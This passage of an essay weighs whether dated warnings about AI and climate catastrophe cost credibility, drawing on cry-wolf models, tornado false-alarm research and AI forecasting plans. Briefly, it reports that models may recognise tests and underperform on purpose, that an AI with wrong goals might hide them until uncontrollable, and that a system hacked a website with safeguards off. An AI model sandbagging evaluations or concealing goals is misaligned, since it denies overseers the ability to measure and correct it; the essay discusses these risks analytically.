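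Under the same rule, Ana's lost credibility may matter little in practice. A precaution that lasts a year and costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. The onlooker should take it at the start, when the chance is 12%, and should still take it after ten quiet years, when Ana is very probably wrong but the chance is 5.5%.

An essay on climate politics in Asterisk similarly argues that uncertainty about how much carbon people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond and how well societies will adapt is reason enough to cut emissions and build sturdier infrastructure. It criticizes campaigners for abandoning this argument in favor of temperature thresholds and claims that disaster is certain and already here. But it concedes that the activism around 1.5°C "arguably" worked, since Joe Biden adopted the target as US president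 and his administration passed large subsidies for clean energy.

A warning based on uncertainty needs no date, so it can't miss one, but it is less useful for explaining why governments should act this year rather than next. The rule also becomes dangerous when the possible loss is enormous. If everyone could die, it justifies almost any expense, however far-fetched the threat. Using it sensibly requires some grounds for the probability and an honest estimate of what the precaution would achieve. If a treaty would halve the loss rather than prevent it, the threat must be twice as likely to justify the same expense.

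Roulston and Smith also consider whether the boy should shout less often if he can't make the villagers more patient. They assume that the share of villagers who respond equals the probability at which he starts shouting, so if he waits until he is 60% sure, 60% of them come. If running up the hill takes very little effort, and the boy is as likely to face one probability of a wolf as any other, the loss he prevents is proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*²), where *t* is his threshold. This is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. A boy who uses that threshold prevents nearly four times as much loss as one who shouts at 10%. Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

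This is a respectable argument for the reticence that Hansen complained about. A scientist who stays quiet about less likely dangers might protect more people. But the advantage depends on confident forecasts being fairly common. Roulston and Smith found that when such forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for issuing a warning reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. They also had to assume how people respond to false alarms, which they described as poorly understood.

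### The doctor and the dose

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people often wrongly count a warning as a failed prediction. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a patient who wants to try a new drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor advises against taking more. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor for being "wrong" three times, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

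The doctor said only that 250 mg might be fatal. If the doctor thought each of the first three doses had a 10% chance of killing the patient, then by that estimate the patient had a 73% chance of surviving all three, so the patient was wrong to think that surviving them refuted the warning.

Alexander makes a similar calculation about the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that sending Ukraine new kinds of weapons would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of this is 2% for each new kind of weapon under one theory and zero under another. Someone who started with even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability after three new kinds have been sent without a nuclear attack. Alexander also considers a pundit who wrongly announces that Fidel Castro is about to die. The sensible response is to go back to the actuarial tables, which show the risk of death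 rising with age, rather than conclude that Castro will live forever.

He sees the patient's mistake in the dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have required tests of very large models. He says some opponents argued that people who had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, and then 10²⁴, had discredited themselves because those models turned out to be safe.

Alexander doesn't excuse every repeated warning. His character "Penny Panic" announces before each election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Unlike the danger of a drug whose dose keeps rising, this risk doesn't grow each time. If Penny puts the chance at 90%, an onlooker who thinks it is practically zero but trusts her judgment as much as their own would start at 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, that estimate should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%,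 she would have lost hardly any trust.

The comparison with drugs is persuasive because everyone knows that any drug is toxic at some dose. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Few people would disagree, but many more would dispute that AI will at some point kill everyone. His argument therefore defends the warning that AI will become dangerous better than the warning that it will kill everyone, and it doesn't show how close AI is to being dangerous.

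### When nothing counts against a warning

A doctor who says "this might be the one" at every dose can never be wrong, and the patient learns nothing from hearing it again. A warning that fits every outcome carries no information, which is a serious objection to Alexander's defence. On his own figures, a 2% warning can in principle fail, but it would take 146 new weapons without a nuclear attack to lower the theory's probability from 50% to 5%. The same arithmetic that keeps a careful forecaster from being discredited unfairly also makes a bad one hard to discredit.

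Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting something besides the catastrophe. The doctor might say a certain enzyme will rise in the patient's blood well before the dose becomes fatal. If 500 mg leaves the enzyme unchanged, the patient has reason to trust the doctor less. The predictions about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded served this purpose, and people who refuse to name a year could still make similar ones.

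In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But the best-known warnings of 2023 had not predicted that those systems would end the world. Neither the open letter calling for a six-month pause nor the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse.

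Roose's charge is stronger against some proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level, Llama 2, for anyone to download. People who saw Llama 2 do no great harm may mistake the proposed precaution for a failed prediction of disaster.

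Few AI safety advocates have made dated predictions of catastrophe that then failed. The undated warnings haven't been refuted, but this doesn't count in their favor, because nothing could have refuted them in so short a time. Christiano's prediction of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months is easier to check, because that period ends in 2027.

### Three false alarms in four

Unlike the villagers in Aesop's fable, Americans still respond to tornado warnings, even though about three in four are false alarms. Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, analysed almost 21,000 American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that warnings issued six to ten minutes ahead reduced expected deaths by about half compared with no warning.

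However, false alarms do seem to lead to more deaths. For each tornado, Sutter and Simmons worked out what share of the state's warnings over the previous 12 months had been false. They allowed for the strength of the storm, the time of day, the number of mobile homes and other factors. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (about 12 percentage points), a tornado was expected to kill 10% more people and injure 9% more. In their earlier paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they measured the false alarm rate over several areas and periods, and the increases were 12–29% for deaths and 14–32% for injuries. They concluded in that paper that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

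These estimates depend on a small number of storms. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half the deaths. The same analysis found that tornadoes with more than 15 minutes' warning killed more people than tornadoes with none, which Sutter and Simmons attributed to a few exceptionally deadly storms. Such storms could also distort the result on false alarms. The researchers also had no data on whether anyone took shelter.

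In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a storm what they had done in response. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But the actual number of false alarms in a county didn't predict how many people *thought* there had been, and it is hard to see how they could have learned to ignore warnings from false alarms they hadn't noticed. Perhaps they came to trust warnings less without being able to say how many had been false, or perhaps these counties differ in some other way.

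Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people's impressions of how accurate warnings were partly reflected the actual record. In their large regional survey, people who thought the warnings inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust. Scientists who keep quiet to protect their credibility can therefore also lose it by failing to warn.

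The evidence that false alarms don't discredit later warnings is about as good. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local tornado warnings. On average, people thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%. People's estimates were unrelated to the actual rate in their area, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. When no tornado came, people mainly felt relief and gratitude.

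This could be because taking shelter makes people notice false alarms, rather than because false alarms make people more careful. Someone who spends half an hour in a cupboard under the stairs will remember that no tornado came, while someone who ignored the warning may never find out. What people say they would do next time is also weaker evidence than what they do.

Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites an analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily before one hurricane will evacuate again. False alarms probably reduce people's response somewhat, but these studies don't show a few false alarms destroying it, as happens in the fable.

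### Salting the roads

In an experiment, researchers can control the number of false alarms. LeClerc had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights and analysed the results of 354 students. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised some of the students, and it recommended salt at different probabilities of frost for different groups, which varied the number of false alarms. Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of frost.

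| Computer recommends salt when chance of frost is at least | Share of recommendations that were false alarms | Average trust (scale of 1 to 6) | Expected loss per night, advice only | Expected loss per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

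Students trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms. But the advice they trusted most was the worst, because it left so many icy roads unsalted. Following it exactly would have cost $1,138 a night, compared with $920 for the best advice. A forecaster who cares only about being trusted will therefore warn too seldom.

Showing the probability helped much more than cutting false alarms. With the best advice, it closed almost half of the gap between students' losses and the $920 they could have lost. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. In the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) concluded that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

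Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a clearer cry-wolf effect. Their players faced a possible loss of 100 tokens in each of 100 rounds and could pay to avoid it. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the chance of loss was above 75%. When the chance was that high, players who saw the probability bought protection 88% of the time, while those who saw only a recommendation to buy did so 62% of the time. Players became less likely to follow such forecasts as errors built up, especially when they had seen only recommendations. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty conveyed by a recommendation without a probability. In a second experiment, they explained how the computer arrived at its recommendations, but this did little to make up for the missing probability.

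This is good evidence for putting a probability on a warning, and LeClerc reports that people also generally made better decisions about climate when projections included the uncertainty. But in LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw a chance of frost of around 17–23% salted less than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth the money. Warnings of catastrophe often involve modest probabilities and huge losses, so people may feel reassured by an honest probability and do nothing.

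LeClerc suggested comparing the risk with its usual level. In one set of forecasts, a 17% chance of extreme cold was expressed as odds six times greater than on a typical winter night, which sounds more urgent. LeClerc acknowledged that such comparisons can also make people too cautious. Forecasters can't make such a comparison for superhuman AI, because that risk has no usual level.

### From one county to the whole world

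Tornado warnings are very different from warnings about the climate or AI. The average tornado warning lasted 41 minutes, and people soon knew whether it had been right. They could also respond on their own by going to an inner room. Someone who believes a warning about AI can do very little alone, and the precautions that matter, such as a treaty or a pause, require governments and companies to agree. A small loss of public trust might not change what most people think but could still decide a close vote in a parliament.

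Sheltering in a hallway for half an hour is a small burden for one person, but Sutter and Simmons valued the time that Americans spent under tornado warnings at $3 billion a year, almost two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. If AI is as useful as its developers hope, a needless pause in its development would be a bigger loss for each person than half an hour of their time, so people may be less forgiving of a false alarm about AI than of a false tornado warning.

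Tornado warnings also come from one agency that is right about a quarter of the time, so each warning that comes true can restore some trust. Warnings of global catastrophe come from many people with very different records, and opponents can hold one person's failed date against all of them, as Ebell did with his list of climate predictions. If a warning of global catastrophe did come true, it would be too late to restore trust in later warnings. People also have less reason to believe the danger is real than the villagers in the fable, who knew that wolves existed.

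The town of Carnation is a closer parallel in one way, since its alarm is a signal for the whole community to leave. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a series of false alarms there. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said of the alarm, "I just don't trust it anymore." If nobody else came even the first time, false alarms can't fully explain the empty site, though the resident's distrust does sound like the cry-wolf effect.

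The experiments on stating probabilities are easier to apply to climate and AI, because the difference between "this will happen" and "there is a one-in-five chance" is much the same whatever the danger. The figures for lost trust are harder to apply. *AI 2027* offers an unusually good chance to collect better figures, because 2027 hasn't begun and researchers could still survey the same people before and after it.

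## Where does the comparison break for a capability milestone?

AI warnings have more in common with climate warnings than with tornado warnings. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who read up on AI in the summer of 2026, describes the AI debates as oddly familiar but also lists places where the parallels fail. Seven differences matter to anyone thinking of attaching a year to an AI capability milestone. Most make naming a year riskier than naming 2030 was for climate campaigners.

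### A chosen limit and an expected event

Modellers calculated the 2030 deadline from a temperature limit that governments chose, so the calculation can be correct even if governments miss the deadline. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, however, is wrong if development continues at full speed and no such system appears that year.

*AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tests how large this difference is. The plan is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario year by year. In 2029 an American president proposes cooperation, China accepts, and both sides declare their AI chips and pause all new training. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules. It pauses again in 2035,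 when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and resumes in 2040.

Chips have the role in this plan that fossil fuels have in climate policy. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, since most are in data centres the size of small cities. The two governments would then jointly raise a limit on AI's abilities. When superintelligence arrived would depend on policy, much as warming depends on emissions.

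A capability milestone might depend on policy even more than climate change does. The campaigner points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies and one or two dozen states matter for AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%.

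AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget from which to derive a deadline, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to build a superintelligence. Alexander places the intelligence explosion soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and writes that if trustworthy AIs then asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

A tonne of carbon dioxide also does about the same damage whatever anyone invents, whereas better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to find a method so efficient that limits on giant data centres won't stop it, and wants to restrict what researchers publish. A co-author of the plan replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were the political will.

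Alexander expects any deal to last only a limited time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually a university might have enough computing power to set one off.

A broken AI deal could also leave a faster race than the one it stopped. A climate treaty that collapses after ten years has still kept some carbon dioxide out of the air, but if an AI treaty collapses, companies start again with all the chips made in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this could mean ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His team proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. As Hamamoto describes it, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its in Mongolia,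 so each side would have to wreck its machines or let the other seize them.

The plan also shows that if the forecast of when an AI capability will arrive is wrong, a deadline for action based on it will be wrong too. The fictional president makes the offer in 2029. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. If they are right, the offer comes after the event it was meant to control. Climate scientists have also had to move up their estimates of when warming will reach 1.5°C, but a government that starts cutting emissions two years late still has plenty of emissions left to cut.

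Because of its title, people who remember *AI 2027* could easily mistake *AI 2040* for the same group's revised forecast. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the complaint that *AI 2040* mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. The group gave the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and they don't expect superintelligence to take until 2040.

### What would count as arrival?

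Scientists can measure warming in more than one way, but they all work from much the same thermometer readings, and the choice of method changes the date a threshold is crossed by a few years. AI capability has no agreed scale. The United Nations panel calls AI itself "a moving target" because the term has shifted from hand-written rules to machine learning, then to systems that generate text and systems that act, and sometimes to AGI.

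Forecasters can use a test score instead, but tests become too easy as AI improves. When FrontierMath came out in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of its problems. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, then six months old, at about 25%. In July the UN panel reported a best score of 88%. Once AI gets nearly everything right, the scores can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, and somebody has to write a harder test.

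High scores can also mislead. Models sometimes memorise published answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that scores 90% on a programming test may not be able to build working software. Low scores may mislead too, because a model, unlike air temperature, may change in response to being measured. The UN panel reports that models may recognise when people are testing them, and so could do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

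A loose definition of AGI partly protects a forecaster, since nobody can prove that something so loosely defined failed to arrive. But it also lets other people announce that AGI has arrived, as OpenAI's president did in September 2026. If ordinary life carries on for another year, some people will conclude that AGI was never dangerous, although many of the warnings were about much more capable systems.

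When warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, climate campaigners could reply that the limit refers to a twenty-year average. AI forecasters have no similar reply unless they write down, before the date, which milestone they mean and who will judge whether it has been reached.

### A slope, a cliff or both

If warming passes 1.5°C, there is still good reason to stop it at 1.6°C. The campaigner suspects that AI also has no point where it suddenly goes from safe to dangerous.

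For many harms, that seems right. The UN panel cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. It also cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, though Danish data show almost no effect. Problems like these can grow gradually, and governments can respond as they appear, so a warning about them still holds if its date is off by a year.

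Kokotajlo's argument about losing control does depend on a threshold. An AI with the wrong goals might be smart enough to realise that its developers would correct it, and so hide those goals until nobody could stop it. Developers might see nothing wrong before then. Afterwards they would have no fallback target, as 1.6°C is for a world that misses 1.5°C.

Even so, someone who believes in a cliff can think that every month of delay before it helps. Lifland, one of the plan's authors, estimated how long it would take to get from the Automated Coder to an AI capable of taking over, and the chance that humanity would avoid a takeover. Hamamoto reproduces the estimates, which assume that each policy starts in early 2029:

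| What the United States does | Time between the two milestones | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |
| Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Adds domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% |
| Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% |

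Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. They must also depend on more than time, because the first two rows are only about a month apart but differ by 15 percentage points. But if the general pattern is right, there would still be something worth doing after a missed deadline for AI policy, as there is for climate.

Belief in a cliff also affects what people prepare for. The campaigner regrets that the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that it becomes harder to control which systems get built as the number of developers grows, so society should also adapt to advanced AI. That advice is much more useful for deepfakes and job losses than for an AI that has already taken control.

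People may also be more receptive to warnings about the gradual harms. In a survey by Anthropic that the essay cites, 64% of people were worried about job loss and 27% about rogue AI, which came last. At a UN meeting on AI, the campaigner heard the loudest applause for a call to act on AI's effects on children.

### Checking the forecast in time

Hansen's idea that ice loss would double every decade took almost twenty years of satellite measurements to test. AI forecasts can be tested much sooner. Bengio and colleagues presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, all of which the OECD found plausible. In the slowest, progress stops soon after 2025. In the middle two, AI becomes either a useful assistant or an expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. In the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

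According to the report, published in February, AI could finish software tasks of 20–30 minutes 80% of the time. By May, METR had measured tasks of more than three hours at the same success rate. Progress could still stop before 2030, but later and at a higher level than in the slowest scenario.

These quick checks let people judge AI forecasters on their record, and let the forecasters correct a mistake while it still matters. The disadvantage is that a missed forecast becomes public while the same people are still asking the same officials for a treaty. A sea-level forecast for 2095 carries less of this risk because few of its readers will live to see whether it was right.

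The quick checks mostly test when AI gains an ability, and give little evidence about whether disaster follows. The Independent noted in January that the AI Futures Project's new model included no date for AI dominating humanity.

A government may also have too little time to act after learning whether a forecast was right. Alexander thinks the equipment for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready. If the forecasters are right about 2027, a government that waits for confirmation will get it before the equipment is ready.

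A frightening event doesn't necessarily settle the argument either. The campaigner writes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner also saw a familiar pattern in 2026, after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People were shocked, others explained that testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards, and news coverage moved on. The campaigner draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks a crisis brings rapid change only when it is accompanied by a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas. The campaigner thinks AI policy has plenty of ideas but not yet a broad movement.

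### Who stands behind the number?

Newspapers shortened the IPCC's findings to "twelve years", but anyone who doubted the slogan could look up the report. AI now has two international assessments that resemble the IPCC's in some ways:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies set it up in 1988 | Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
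| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | An independent team of over 30 writers | 40 members who serve in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | 195 countries belong to it | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Full reports | Every 5 to 7 years | January 2025 and February 2026 | Annual, with the first due in 2027 |
| Recommends policies | No | No | No |

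Some of the same people serve on both AI bodies, so agreement between the two is not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers also sit on the panel.

The UN panel is also very new. According to Minkara, its members' first term runs from February 2026 to February 2029. Its July report was preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report in 2027, which may come after the event that Lifland and colleagues forecast. The members affirm "broad" agreement with the July report, but none of them has to endorse every point.

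The UN's AI panel has a wide membership, including scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) drew two lessons for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, which were to make it easier for poorer countries to take part and to design the panel so that people use its findings. The AI panel's membership follows the first lesson, but the second could be harder to apply to AI. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, and that one of the votes against came from the United States, where most of the computing power is. Two of the panel's 40 members are American.

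Neither body has endorsed a date for AGI. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers "cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities". When newspapers misreported Kokotajlo's timeline in January 2026, the AI Futures Project had to issue the correction itself. No neutral body had published a forecast that readers could compare with the headlines.

The science behind AI forecasts is also weaker than climate science. The closest thing AI forecasters have to a law of physics is the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as developers train it with more computing power. These have held across a millionfold range of model sizes, but Bengio and colleagues call them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". They predict technical scores, which may not translate into usefulness. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it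 had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are even less certain. Studies suggest that the computing power needed for the same result falls about threefold each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold annual reduction compounds to 16-fold and a sixfold one to almost 1,300-fold. Climate scientists' uncertainty about the carbon budget, which could move the date by a decade, looks small in comparison.

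The best reply is that an IPCC for AI might not help much. The IPCC takes so long to produce a full report that one begun in early 2020, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2050, might only now be coming out. If Brysse and colleagues are right, a large committee would also tend towards the less dramatic conclusion. Both AI bodies describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may act too late. Bengio and colleagues add that governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work.

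The UN panel plans shorter briefs between its main reports, which should help it report faster. For now, the campaigner's judgement seems fair. Climate scientists had years to build a consensus that reassured policymakers, and people working on AI safety may not have time to do the same.

### Who profits when people believe it?

The fossil fuel industry gained when people doubted climate scientists, and its hostility made it hard to argue that the warnings were advertising. AI companies, by contrast, can profit when people believe that enormously powerful AI is close. The UN panel reports that the leading AI companies' revenues rose from about $2 billion a year in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, and that the biggest data-centre owners' capital spending is on course to rise from roughly $150 billion to $770 billion.

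An AI company executive who says that AI will do most office work within two years is describing both a danger and an investment opportunity. So when people outside these companies give similar dates, they sound like they are repeating a sales pitch. One reader of Marcus's essay on AI warnings called this "criti-hype", criticism that helps spread the companies' claims.

A motive doesn't make a forecast false, though. AI companies gain from the claim that AI will soon be powerful, but they gain much less from the claim that it could kill everyone, which invites regulation. It also matters who makes each claim. The AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell, and Hamamoto reports that its money comes mainly from a charitable fund and one large individual donor.

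A harder problem, which a different messenger wouldn't solve, is that many people want the AI they are being warned about, while nobody wants warming for its own sake. As the campaigner puts it, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and even the slow path in *AI 2040* has the economy roughly doubling every year. Alexander offers a cancer cure by 2035 as one of that path's attractions.

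Such promises may persuade people who would reject a plain request to stop, but they also give everyone else a reason to ask why the cure should be delayed.

### Can a warning bring the danger closer?

Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near worked against their own goal of slowing AI down. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

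Marcus's main example is the dispute between the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth rejected those limits and got a contract with OpenAI instead, which Marcus describes as weak and full of loopholes. He suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

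The "perhaps" is appropriate, because the dispute shows that the government badly wanted the technology but not that safety campaigners were the reason. Officials could see what the products did, company leaders were giving even earlier dates, and many people in Washington feared falling behind China. Better evidence would be an official or investor who cited a safety warning as a reason to speed up, and Marcus names none. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, so at least one warning reached the top of the government, but its effect there is unknown.

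Marcus also assumed that the warnings were exaggerated. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain in which LLMs truly act autonomously", and that he found it unbelievable that all the weaknesses he listed would be gone within two to three years. By September 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Some of those weaknesses may persist, but the people he criticised were more accurate about the speed of progress.

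That doesn't fully answer the charge. An accurate warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful could attract more money and military interest than a foolish one. If so, the calmer, more realistic tone Marcus recommends wouldn't keep the warning from backfiring. A government told that a rival may have superintelligence in 2027 has an obvious reason to speed up its own work. Climate campaigners hardly had to worry about this, because telling a power company that the carbon budget will run out in 2030 gives it little new reason to burn coal.

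Whether a country hurries depends partly on what it believes about its rival. The campaigner remembers when many climate activists dismissed China as an obstacle, and notes that it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay suggests that talk of an AI arms race may suit American companies that would rather avoid strict rules at home. Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would also slow China's.

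Those who publish dates can also reply that if they stayed silent, the debate would still have the dates in company announcements, which come without a request to slow down. Some of the political change has been in the direction the warnings intended. By July 2026, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having only just come around to AI safety, though nobody has shown that the warnings caused this either.

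A dated warning may be less likely to start a race if it also includes a proposal for the rival. *AI 2040* is an attempt at such a warning, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Marcus rejects the dates but still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.
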